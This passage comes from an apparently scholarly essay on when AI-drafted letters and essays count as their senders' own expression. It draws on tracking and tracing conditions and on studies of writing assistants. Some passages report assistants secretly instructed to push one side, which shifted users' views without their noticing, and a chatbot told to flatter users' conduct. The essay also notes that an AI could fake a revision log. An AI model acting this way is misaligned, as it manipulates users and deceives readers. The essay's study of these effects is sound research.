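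They have some evidence of distrust. Teachers suspect their students' essays, and some students have faced false accusations. Battisti describes an experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues in which algorithmic replies made conversations faster and warmer, but people judged their partners more negatively if they suspected them of using such replies. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), readers trained in the humanities did no better than chance at telling AI poems from human ones, so a suspicious reader could not rely on the poem alone, though the result doesn't show that readers have become distrustful.

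Green argued that tears would stop expressing grief if everyone could cry at will. Distrust would matter for the same reason, because apologies could lose some of their power. A woman might write every word of a letter herself, with complete control over the text, and still be unable to show her remorse to a reader who has seen too many generated letters. Robbins and Blundell don't say this explicitly, but it is the most persuasive reading of their claim that "we" are losing control, since it applies even to people who never use AI.

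The evidence that expression will lose value is thinner. Robbins and Blundell cite a prediction that people who work in music will lose a quarter of their income because of AI, but earnings could fall even if listeners cared as much as ever about human songs. They also compare AI outputs to fake luxury goods and ask why anyone would pay for the real thing if nobody could tell the difference.

Robbins and Blundell also consider the opposite possibility, that a child's clumsy painting might become more precious, just as people came to value homemade biscuits with uneven edges when factories began to make perfect ones. They answer that AI can imitate clumsiness too, and expect high school students to ask it for essays with mistakes in them.

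Their answer shows that mistakes are a poor sign of human work, but people also value their grandmother's biscuits because they know who baked them. Expression may well gain value where the audience can watch it happen, as in a conversation, a concert or an apology made in person. Cao notes that AI affects comedy and choreography less directly than screenwriting, because they depend more on live performance. This doesn't much help novelists or people who have to apologise by letter.

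As for discouragement, Robbins and Blundell cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which people performed better with generative AI but were then less motivated and more bored when they did similar tasks without it. They also mention a survey in which 92% of students said they used generative AI for their essays, which could range from checking spelling to handing in a generated text. The study is the better evidence, though people can lose interest in a task without losing the wish to express themselves. AI may also encourage expression by people who never had the skills for it. Cao mentions untrained people who can now make images, music or films, and Lavazza's Jamie might have said nothing without help.

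How discouraged people feel probably depends on whether they are competing. Robbins and Blundell compare students to cyclists who feel they can't win without doping because everyone else is doing it. One of them also has a partner who writes poems for her, which she finds lovely, romantic and cheesy. He dislikes technology and would never willingly use AI, but she imagines that if he felt differently, he might use it because he suspected she wanted something better. She could then tell him that she didn't. A student who fears that her essay will look worse than the generated ones may be right, because her teacher has to grade them all.

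## When an AI-written text is still the user's own expression

Robbins and Blundell accept that a person can transform a chatbot's text enough to make it her own expression, but they give no clear test for when she has done so. The tracking and tracing conditions could serve as one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote them for weapons, cars and automated decisions, so applying them to letters and poems is an inference they did not make.

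### Would the text have been different?

Applied to expression, tracking requires that a text would have been different if the speaker had thought or felt something else. Nozick's four conditions for knowledge help to make this more exact. Suppose Daniel uses a chatbot to apologise to his aunt for mocking her singing. The letter tracks his remorse if:

1. He feels remorse.
2. He sends a text that presents him as feeling it.
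3. If he felt none, he would not send such a text.
4. If he felt remorse but the chatbot had happened to produce a different draft, he would still end up sending a text that presents him as feeling it.

As with the Christchurch letters, the third condition depends more on the sender than on the software. It also depends on the sender when a letter is handwritten, since a practised liar can write a dishonest letter without a chatbot.

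The fourth condition deals with luck. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, imagine Jo, who refines her prompts until an image generator gives her exactly the picture she wants. They think she may have control even if she gets that picture on the first try, provided she would have successfully corrected a different one. Likewise, Daniel could have control over a first draft he sends unchanged, if he would have fixed or rejected a draft with the wrong excuse.

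Tracking can also be coarse or fine. If Daniel mocked his aunt because he envied the attention she was getting, but the letter attributes it to thoughtlessness, then the letter tracks the fact that he is sorry but not what he is sorry for, much like a greeting card. That may be enough for a note about a broken cup, but an apology for humiliating someone probably needs finer tracking.

Self-expression differs from control over machines when the speaker's own reasons are poor. Veluwenkamp wants a machine to follow the reasons that really count for or against an act. A writing tool built on that principle would produce the apology Daniel *ought* to make. His aunt might deserve a letter full of remorse, but if he is only half sorry and still thinks she showed off, that letter would misrepresent him. To express him, the text has to reflect what he actually thinks and feels, including the parts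 he isn't proud of.

### The speaker has to understand it

For expression, tracing requires that the speaker understand the text and be willing to answer for it. With a weapon, a commander, a designer or anyone else in the chain can meet the tracing condition, but with expression it has to be the speaker. When Daniel's mother apologised on his behalf without his knowledge, she understood her words and could answer for them, but that didn't make the apology his.

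The original condition also accepts someone who is merely in a position to understand. This makes sense for weapons, because an officer who had the manual and the time to read it shouldn't escape blame by not reading it. But to express himself in a letter, Daniel has to actually know what it says, though not necessarily word for word. He couldn't read the Portuguese translation of his earlier letter, but he knew its contents because he had written the original.

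Taking responsibility for a text is also not enough to make it the user's own expression. A manager who signs 200 condolence letters without reading them is responsible for their mistakes, even if an assistant or a chatbot wrote them. If one letter gives the wrong name for a widow's husband, she can rightly complain to the manager. But he has not expressed sympathy for her, and may not even know that her husband is dead.

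Tracking can't make up for this. A Secretary Agent with enough information about its owner's opinions might write letters that varied as her opinions did, and she might agree in advance to answer for all of them. But if she never found out what was in a letter, it would be more natural to say the agent had reported her opinion than that she had expressed it.

### A philosophy paper as a test case

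The closest existing attempt to apply the two conditions in this way concerns academic writing. *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (Loi, 2026), which is a single paper despite its title, asks what authors should disclose when they do ethics research with a lot of help from AI. The paper, which first appeared in November 2025, is itself an example of such research. Language models drafted passages under Loi's direction, and Loi accepted some of their suggestions and overrode others.

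Loi says philosophers disagree about whether it matters who or what produced an argument. If ethics is a search for moral truths, readers can judge an argument on its merits. But in a tradition that runs from Socrates through Kierkegaard and Nietzsche, philosophy is partly the author's own engagement with the question. Readers used to infer that engagement from the prose. Now AI can produce "an argument that no agent stands behind", so Loi wants authors to provide records that let readers on either side judge for themselves.

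Loi cites both conditions but relies mainly on tracing, and changes it in the way expression seems to require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked for understanding by "some human person", whereas Loi asks whether the person who directed the work understood the result and endorses it as their own contribution. The records should help readers answer three questions:

- Where did human judgment operate, and where did the author depart from what the AI produced?
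- How did the questions and ideas develop?
- Is there good reason to believe that the author understood and endorsed the result?

To answer them, an author supplies a short declaration of how they used AI, an index to the records, an argument that the records are adequate, a log of revisions, and the instructions that guided the drafting. Each log entry gives the old text, the new text, the model, and the reason for the change. The log is also the best evidence of tracking, because it can show that a passage changed when the author disagreed with it.

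Loi acknowledges several weaknesses. The framework has been tried on only one paper, and its author did the assessment. The models drafted much of the record, and the public archive leaves out the original conversations, which Loi offers on request. An AI could also fabricate a convincing log. Loi replies that readers look for different things, so no single fake would satisfy them all. That seems optimistic, since a model that can fake one kind of evidence can probably fake several. A suspicious reader would do better to ask for the conversations.

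The hardest problem is how much an author has to understand. Loi approved a passage about Sartre as philosophically sound without having the specialist knowledge to defend it against experts, and leaves open whether that is enough. Perhaps an author should at least be able to explain what the passage claims, why the argument needs it and what would justify withdrawing it. Loi could well meet that standard for the Sartre passage, while someone who kept it because it sounded learned would not.

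### Endorsing a text afterwards

A person endorses a text when they understand it and accept it as saying what they mean. Sparrow et al. offer a good argument that endorsement can be enough to make a factual claim the person's own. They compare an AI's output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be reliable, but nobody has claimed anything. When a person vouches for the output, it becomes a judgment they may have to defend. A doctor who checks a chatbot's summary of a patient's condition and signs it has therefore asserted what it contains, even if she wrote none of it.

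They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted and could not have vouched for. A junior doctor whose hospital automatically adds her name to such summaries might be held responsible for them without having endorsed any of them.

Endorsement is less convincing for feelings, because it is easy to agree with a well-written text. Suppose Daniel gets a draft that blames envy, finds it moving and accepts it. If he would have accepted a draft about thoughtlessness or too much wine just as readily, his aunt can learn very little about him from his acceptance. She can learn more if he would have rejected those drafts. Endorsement can therefore help make a text track what he feels, but it can't replace that tracking.

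The draft may also change him. Daniel reads that he could not bear to hear his aunt praised and thinks, yes, that was it. He may have recognised a motive he had been hiding from himself, as people sometimes do when a friend suggests one. Or he may have adopted a plausible story, and the feeling came from the text. He can't easily tell which, but the first is more likely if he remembers moments at the dinner that fit the explanation and still believes it a week later.

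When he endorses the text also matters. If he sends the letter unread and agrees with every word when his aunt later quotes it back to him, he can tell her so, and from then on the words are his. But he can't truthfully claim that he meant them when he sent the letter.

### Speaking through a proxy

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) proposes dividing the author's role between a machine, which supplies the content and form of a message, and a person or company, which bears responsibility for it. Nickel points out that Google Maps can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered, so their content doesn't come directly from any engineer. But it would be absurd to hold the software accountable for them. Nickel compares such systems to a girl called Lisa, whose father Bart sends her to buy flour. She chooses the bag, but anyone who wants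 to know why they bought flour should ask Bart.

This leaves the question of who plays Bart's part. Mitchell Green, who wrote *Self-Expression*, and Jan Michel suggest in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022) that artificial speakers characteristically speak on behalf of the humans who created them. That may be true of a company's own customer service bot, but it doesn't fit Daniel's letter. If his aunt has received an apology from anyone, it is from Daniel, not the engineers who built the chatbot. When a user sends a text to someone else under his own name, he is the obvious person to answer for it.

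In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that treating chatbots as proxies can't explain everything they do. If you order chocolate through a future version of Amazon's Alexa, your contract is with Amazon. But if the device wrongly tells you that a film starts at 8 pm, Löhr thinks it would be odd to hold Amazon to this, because the device is still learning about you and nobody at the company controlled what it said. Statements and promises create duties towards a particular person, and here no human seems to owe you anything. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak.

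Amazon may be easier to hold responsible than Löhr allows, since it chose to sell a device that makes statements while it is still learning. In any case, the responsibility gap mostly closes once a user passes the text on. If Daniel copies the wrong time into a message to his aunt and she misses the film, she can blame Daniel.

Proxies work less well for expressing feelings. Nickel imagines a computer that informs a patient of a cancer diagnosis by saying "We are sorry to deliver bad news", to show that a machine can convey something without stating it. The hospital can be responsible for the diagnosis, but if nobody there has looked at this patient's results, it is hard to say who is sorry. A proxy can't feel sorry on someone's behalf, though it can commit them to a price or a delivery date they haven't thought about.

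### Why blame comes more easily than credit

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that people can deserve blame for harm they cause through carelessness alone, but deserve credit for something good only if it took effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text without checking it may therefore deserve plenty of blame if it does harm, but hardly any credit if it helps people. Similarly, the manager's carelessness makes him answerable for his 200 unread letters, but it doesn't make them his own expression.

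Some of the same researchers later tested public opinion. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues told 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about Robin, who quickly skims a blog post before putting it online. In different versions of the story, Robin had written the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

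Participants in the United Kingdom gave Robin about 19 points less credit for writing the post with the standard model than for writing it without AI. The gap was about 25 points in the United States and 12 in China, and a programming error ruled out this comparison in Singapore. With the personalised model, Robin got nearly as much credit as for writing without AI, and the differences were not statistically significant. Blame depended little on which model Robin used, although British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing without AI.

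The result for the personalised model is surprising, because Robin did no more work on this post than with the standard one. Participants may have given credit for the earlier writing used to train it. That could be a fair way to assign credit, but it is a poor guide to whether the post expresses what the user thinks or feels. A model trained on Daniel's old letters would imitate how he usually sounds and perhaps what he used to think, but it wouldn't reflect his change of heart on Sunday unless he told it. Expression also doesn't require much effort. Someone who blurts out "I'm so sorry" may express himself well without earning any credit as a writer.

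### When many people share the credit

Khosrowi and colleagues think that users, developers, the people whose work went into the training data and even the AI system can all contribute to an AI output, so it is a mistake to look for a single creator. In their view, each deserves credit according to how much their contribution mattered, which depends on what the output would have been like without that contribution, how much control the contributor had and how original the contribution was. A user who first thinks of a cheese wheel shaped like Donald Trump rolling down a hill contributes something original, while one who types "cat on a mat" and is happy with any result contributes very little.

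They also describe control as zero-sum, so that the less a user has, the more the system has, but this overlooks chance. With a different random starting point, the same prompt could have given Jake a completely different cat. They themselves measure control by how reliably someone or something would have produced the same features, and by that measure neither Jake nor the system had much control over the details.

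Others doubt that anyone can divide the credit. Chang (2026) argues that nobody can separate an AI system's contributions from its user's, because the system's behaviour is partly random and develops along with the user's. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that AI-generated texts have no author, only a curator who discovers them.

Self-expression doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Daniel's translator deserves credit for her Portuguese, and countless writers produced the text that trained his chatbot, but none of them is apologising to his aunt. A letter that many people contributed to can still express one person, if it depends on what he thinks and he understands it. Even if Vlaad is right that Daniel is only the letter's curator, Daniel might express himself by choosing it, as he did when he copied out lines from a poem. The mixing that Chang describes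 is a bigger problem for his aunt, who may want to know which parts came from him.

### Two letters and an email

Suppose Daniel gives the chatbot a full account of the dinner, including his envy. The draft mentions that he was tired, and he cuts this because it sounds like an excuse. He also removes a plea for forgiveness, since he doesn't want to put pressure on her, and rewrites most of the rest. In another version of the story, he types "apology to my aunt for making fun of her singing" and sends the result unread. To compare the letters, we can ask what would have happened if things had been different:

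| What if... | Detailed prompt, heavy editing | One-line prompt, sent unread |
|---|---|---|
| he had been thoughtless, not envious? | He would have written a different account | His aunt would have got much the same letter |
| he had realised that he wasn't sorry? | He could have stopped while editing | He would have had to realise it before typing the prompt |
| the draft had blamed the wine? | He would have cut the excuse | His aunt would have read it |

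The edited letter meets both conditions, even if the chatbot wrote many of its sentences. Phrases he kept only because nothing was wrong with them may express little, but that is also true of most phrases in handwritten letters. The unread letter fails the tracing condition because he doesn't know what is in it. It also tracks his feelings only coarsely. Sending it can show that he is sorry if he wouldn't have asked the chatbot for an apology otherwise. But the letter's account of what he felt that evening is not his, although he will have to answer for it if it hurts his aunt.

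A real case is harder to judge. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the diversity office of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its community about caring for one another. An associate dean, an assistant dean and a graduate student signed the email. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), a note in small print described the text as a "paraphrase" from ChatGPT.

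It was clear who had to answer for the email. *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (Perrotta, 2023) reports that the associate dean apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment". *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* (Castillo, 2023) adds that two associate deans stepped back from their duties. The apology also affirmed that the office believed in the email's message of inclusivity. The senders could thus endorse the message and still think it was wrong to write it with ChatGPT.

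It is less clear whether the email tracked anyone's concern for the students. According to The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*, which drew on The Washington Post, it didn't mention any Vanderbilt organisation that students could contact for support. Someone thinking of frightened students would probably have included one. But people also write generic condolences without AI, and the word "paraphrase" doesn't show how much the senders rewrote.

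HuffPost reported that a student whose sister attends Michigan State objected to the office having a computer write a message about community "because you can’t be bothered to reflect on it yourself". An office speaks for many people, so its email may not have to match any one person's grief. The student could still expect somebody there to have thought about the shooting before writing about it.

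Readers learned about ChatGPT from the office's own note. Loi warns that disclosing AI use hurts authors' reputations, which tempts others to keep quiet. After the reaction at Vanderbilt, another office in the same position would have had a good reason to leave the note out.

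## What experiments show about writing with AI

People often leave AI out when they sign a text, even if they don't feel that the text is theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to produce four postcards each from New York and upload them to a blog-style website. Each person wrote one card unaided, changed up to 30 words in a card written by the language model GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 cards, and accepted one GPT-3 card without choosing or editing it. Participants then rated on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI, and who had controlled it.

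The participants felt much less ownership of all three kinds of AI card than of the card they had written alone. They could type anything into the author field, but for each kind only six or seven of the 30 named AI as an author. One participant explained, "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered", which is similar to what the student said about Vanderbilt's email.

The form made a large difference. In December 2022 the team gave 96 other people a menu of possible authors that included AI, and 71 credited the AI. Many of the earlier participants may therefore not have thought of naming a machine. The 96 also received a card attributed to a person called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written it too. They credited Sasha slightly more often than the AI, and felt a little less ownership of the card with her name.

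Researchers measure this feeling, which psychologists call psychological ownership, far more often than they measure tracking or tracing. The postcard study could hardly test tracking, because the participants had not been on the trip that the cards described. It does show that felt control can be fairly accurate. People felt more in control when they edited a card than when they chose one, but choosing among three cards felt no different from being handed one. This matches how little such a choice determines, which is at most 1.6 bits of the text.

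Draxler and colleagues also trained the model on participants' own writing for half of the first group, and falsely told the other half that they had done the same. The training made no difference to ownership, but there were just 15 people in each half, and the trained model's cards were only slightly closer to their style. By contrast, *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that personalisation raised average ownership scores by 0.43 points, after two kinds of AI assistance had lowered them by 1.03 and 0.85. However, a text can feel like a person's own because it matches their style and still not say what they think.

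### Longer prompts

People who put more into a prompt feel that more of the result is theirs. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people produce stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns, such as boy, boat and cat. Participants could submit one prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo and could not edit the result, so the prompt was their only control over the story. The researchers used software to score how similar in meaning each prompt was to its story.

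| How the participant made the story | Ownership (1 to 7) | Similarity of prompt and story (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 0.43 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 0.59 |
| Wrote the story unaided | 6.29 | Same text |

Judging by the similarity scores, the stories people felt they owned also contained more of what they had asked for, so the feeling seems to have had some basis. This is indirect evidence about tracking, and it concerns invented plots rather than people's real thoughts.

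In a second experiment, 34 other people had to write even longer prompts, up to 250 words. Their ownership scores stayed at about 4.6, compared with 6.2 for unaided writing. Some of these prompts were longer than the stories, so the people who wrote them did at least as much writing as they would have done alone. But they gave up the final wording, which seems to matter to people even when the plot is theirs.

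Few users will write 150 words unless they have to, so Joshi and Vogel tested a submit button that people had to hold down for up to 20 or 60 seconds if their prompt was short. Among 156 participants, prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary button and about 75 with either delay, though some people preferred to hold the button instead of writing more. The researchers did not measure ownership, but a follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), reports that such methods can increase it too.

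Feeling ownership may affect what people do later. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written for them, and that those who felt more ownership were more likely to start acting on their goals. The study was about goals rather than letters, but many apologies contain a promise to do better. If Daniel feels that the promise to his aunt is the chatbot's, he may be less likely to keep it.

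### Remembering what one wrote

The tracing condition, applied to expression, requires people to know what their text says. In the best-known experiment relevant to this, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI, and the third had no tools. Each person wrote three short essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each, on questions such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support. After each essay, an interviewer asked them to quote a sentence from it and say how much of the essay was theirs.

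| Session | Quoted correctly, ChatGPT | Quoted correctly, no tools | Claimed full ownership, ChatGPT | Claimed full ownership, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The gap in the first session is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few people. It nearly closed in the second session, when everyone expected the question. ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to, but did not remember one just from producing the essay.

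In the first session, 15 of the 18 people who searched the web quoted their essays correctly, but only six claimed full ownership, so people can know a text well without feeling that it is entirely theirs. More of the ChatGPT users, half of them, claimed full ownership, though none could quote their essays.

In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) set out its weaknesses. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and unaided writers used ChatGPT, and the original paper reports opposite results on quoting for that session in two places. The study's most publicised finding was that brain recordings showed weaker connections among ChatGPT users. Stanković and colleagues reply that the analysis counted connections that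 were stronger in one group than in another, which does not measure how active anyone's brain was overall. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported similar warnings from other scientists, and the project's own page calls the work preliminary.

Their most important objection for tracing is that reciting a sentence is a poor test of understanding. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a much better test, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

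### Assistants with an opinion

Experiments with slanted writing assistants provide the most direct evidence about tracking. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which they could accept word by word or ignore. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the model to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad.

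Participants whose AI assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone, according to 500 people who judged the posts sentence by sentence. Haste explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it remained among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Participants also did more than accept suggestions. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

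If a text reflects what its author thinks, its content should be much the same whatever the software suggests. Random assignment tests this because the groups should have held similar opinions on average before they started. Their posts differed because their assistants did, so the posts reflected the assistant to some extent.

The participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far the other way. A writer's endorsement of her post is therefore a weak safeguard, because the assistant may have changed her opinion along with the text.

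The writers' changes of mind are troubling because they would probably have moved in the other direction with the other assistant, and few of them realised it. Only 10% thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, and only 30% when it disagreed. Most also denied that it had affected their argument, so their sense of being in control was a poor guide to how much control they had.

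The software repeated its hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, so that the model's text kept favoring the same side even when the participant argued the opposite. An ordinary chatbot would usually steer users less strongly. The survey also came right after the task, so it can't show how long the new opinions lasted.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how people can be careful and still end up with the assistant's view. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. They kept the ability to reject suggestions but lost some control over the earlier step of thinking of something to say. The study did not isolate causes, and its assistant was deliberately opinionated.

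### Do warnings help?

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in all. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that about three quarters of participants found the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced.

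Warning people about the bias in the AI's suggestions, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions also changed attitudes more than showing people ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people persuading themselves by writing the view down.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Dolan reports that attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Perhaps they wrote similar points in their own words, or perhaps just reading the suggestions was enough. Either way, an AI can influence what someone thinks even if she uses none of its words.

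Warnings have had limited effect in other research too. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Someone in Daniel's position might talk to such a chatbot before deciding whether he owes anyone an apology, and a label would probably not help him much.

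Other changes might do more. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing AI when the researchers presented it as having values. But people can rely less on an assistant without being less influenced by it, as those who rejected every suggestion show. In the 2023 study, Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, because they feared that stating an opinion would commit participants to it. The same effect might help a writer, who could note down what she thinks before she turns the assistant on. Neither study tested this.

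### Texts that grow alike

An AI assistant can also make people's writing more alike without promoting any opinion. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks connected with their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. With suggestions, the Indian participants moved towards Western styles in both what they wrote about and how they wrote it. The suggestions also saved the Indian participants less effort than they saved the Americans.

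Earlier experiments had found something similar within a single culture. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a large computing conference, summarises several of them. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people varied less when the writers used a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a language model came up with similar ideas, while each felt more productive. No user could have noticed the similarity, because each saw only her own ideas.

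Two newer studies tested what happens when a model rewrites a text a person has already finished. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had several models revise human essays in response to expert feedback. Every model moved the essays in the same direction, towards a style unlike that of any of the human essays. The models also roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language.

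This last result is serious for self-expression. If a model adds feeling to nearly everything it edits, the strength of feeling in a letter partly reflects the software. Daniel might be only mildly embarrassed but send his aunt a letter full of anguish. He could correct it, but only if he noticed that the emotion was exaggerated and not just well expressed.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examines subtler marks, the traces that an author's native language leaves in academic English. Schiller and colleagues worried about the loss of such habits. The traces were already weaker in papers published since chatbots appeared. They weakened further when the researchers had a language model rewrite the abstracts, and this drop was larger than the difference between the periods. The researchers treat it as an upper limit, since most scholars don't have a model rewrite everything.

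Texts can become more alike and still track their authors. A thousand people may write similar condolences because they feel similar things, and an author who asks for standard English gets what she wanted when her Portuguese turns of phrase disappear. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also mentions an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform but left the core content unchanged. A text can thus still track an author's main claims but no longer track how she would have put them. That loss may be acceptable in a research abstract, but it matters more in a love letter.

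### How readers react

Readers don't see how a text was written, so they have to guess, and their guesses affect how they see the writer. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) studied this with the short "smart replies" that messaging apps suggest. The researchers had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text and randomly chose which of them could use Google's suggestions. Afterwards, participants rated their partners and estimated how often their partners had used smart replies.

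The more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering the partner seemed to them. But partners who actually sent more smart replies came across as more cooperative and closer, perhaps because the suggestions tend to be friendly. The randomisation supports the conclusion that using smart replies improved these impressions, but not that suspicion worsened them. People may instead have been more likely to suspect partners they already disliked.

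People were also bad at detecting AI use. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so one explained only about 5% of the variation in the other. Much of the penalty must therefore have fallen on the wrong people, as Robbins and Blundell feared.

Later evidence for the penalty depends largely on how researchers test for it. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, reports that people react badly when they read an imaginary case and learn that AI was involved, especially if the message is emotional. Results from live conversations are more mixed. One study, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), reports a null result.

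Openly disclosing AI use has a more consistent effect. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 evaluations from 261 readers, who learned how much AI had contributed to six kinds of text. Disclosure generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially in social and personal messages. Readers explained that such texts seemed less sincere and showed less effort. Those who knew more about AI minded less, and some approved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 further experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure reduced trust even among people who already suspected AI use.

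None of these reactions reveals whether a text matched what its writer felt or whether she understood it. Hohenstein's participants felt warmer toward partners whose friendly wording came partly from Google, and Nakano's readers rated authors lower without knowing how carefully they had worked. The reactions still matter on Green's account of expression, because a text can show a feeling only to someone prepared to take it as evidence. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a text reflects its writer. It reports that AI assistance systematically changes how readers see writers and their opinions, which it calls distortion. On that evidence, a writer can approve every word of a text and still give readers a different impression of what she thinks than she would have given unaided.

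Disclosure therefore puts honest writers in a difficult position. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also describes research suggesting that readers distrust AI-written text when they believe that some texts come from AI and others don't. Most people's inboxes now contain such a mix. If Daniel tells his aunt that he used a chatbot, she will probably think less of his letter, and if he says nothing, she may suspect that he used one anyway.

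## Speaking through assistive devices that predict words

Daniel can avoid his aunt's suspicion by writing to her without a chatbot. Many people who cannot speak have no such easy alternative, because without some kind of prediction they could say only a fraction of what they want to. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who type in order to talk usually manage 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for ordinary speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. Using a mouse he controlled by moving his head, he typed 6.3 words a minute, or nearly two minutes for a 12-word sentence.

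### From a few letters to a sentence

Older typing aids suggest the next word, while newer ones use a language model to turn a few letters or keywords into whole sentences. Suppose Nadia, who cannot speak and types by looking at letters on a screen, enters "icfh", the first letters of "I can forgive him". The software looks for likely sentences whose words start with those letters, and may take into account what the other person has just said. If a friend has asked about Nadia's brother, it might offer "I can't forgive him", "I can forgive him" and "I can't find him". Nadia picks one, or spells out a word to narrow the list.

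Venugopalan, Seaver and colleagues built SpeakFaster, a system that expands heavily abbreviated text (*Using large language models to accelerate communication*, 2024). It saved 57% more physical actions than traditional prediction, which matters a great deal to someone who tires after a few sentences.

Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, studied what people who rely on typing aids want from language models. They point out that users may go from typing their own phrases to prompting for AI-generated ones and choosing among them. Participants hoped to save time and effort, but wanted the suggestions to match their own style and preferences. Most found the suggestions very or extremely useful, particularly for asking for help with daily tasks, though sometimes none of the four options was any good. *Aging Up AAC* (2024; AAC stands for "augmentative and alternative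 communication") sums up their attitude as enthusiastic but cautious. They worried that language models might end up "undermining autonomy", since it can be hard to make a model produce exactly what one wants.

How much this matters depends on what the user is trying to say. If Nadia is cold, any polite request for a blanket will do. If she is talking about her brother, she may care about every word, but changing one takes her far more effort than it would take Daniel. Weinberg and colleagues note that accepting a suggestion can be quick, while rejecting or editing one often takes disproportionate effort. When Nadia accepts a sentence, we therefore learn that she preferred it to a long delay. That is weaker evidence of endorsement than Daniel accepting a draft he could easily have changed.

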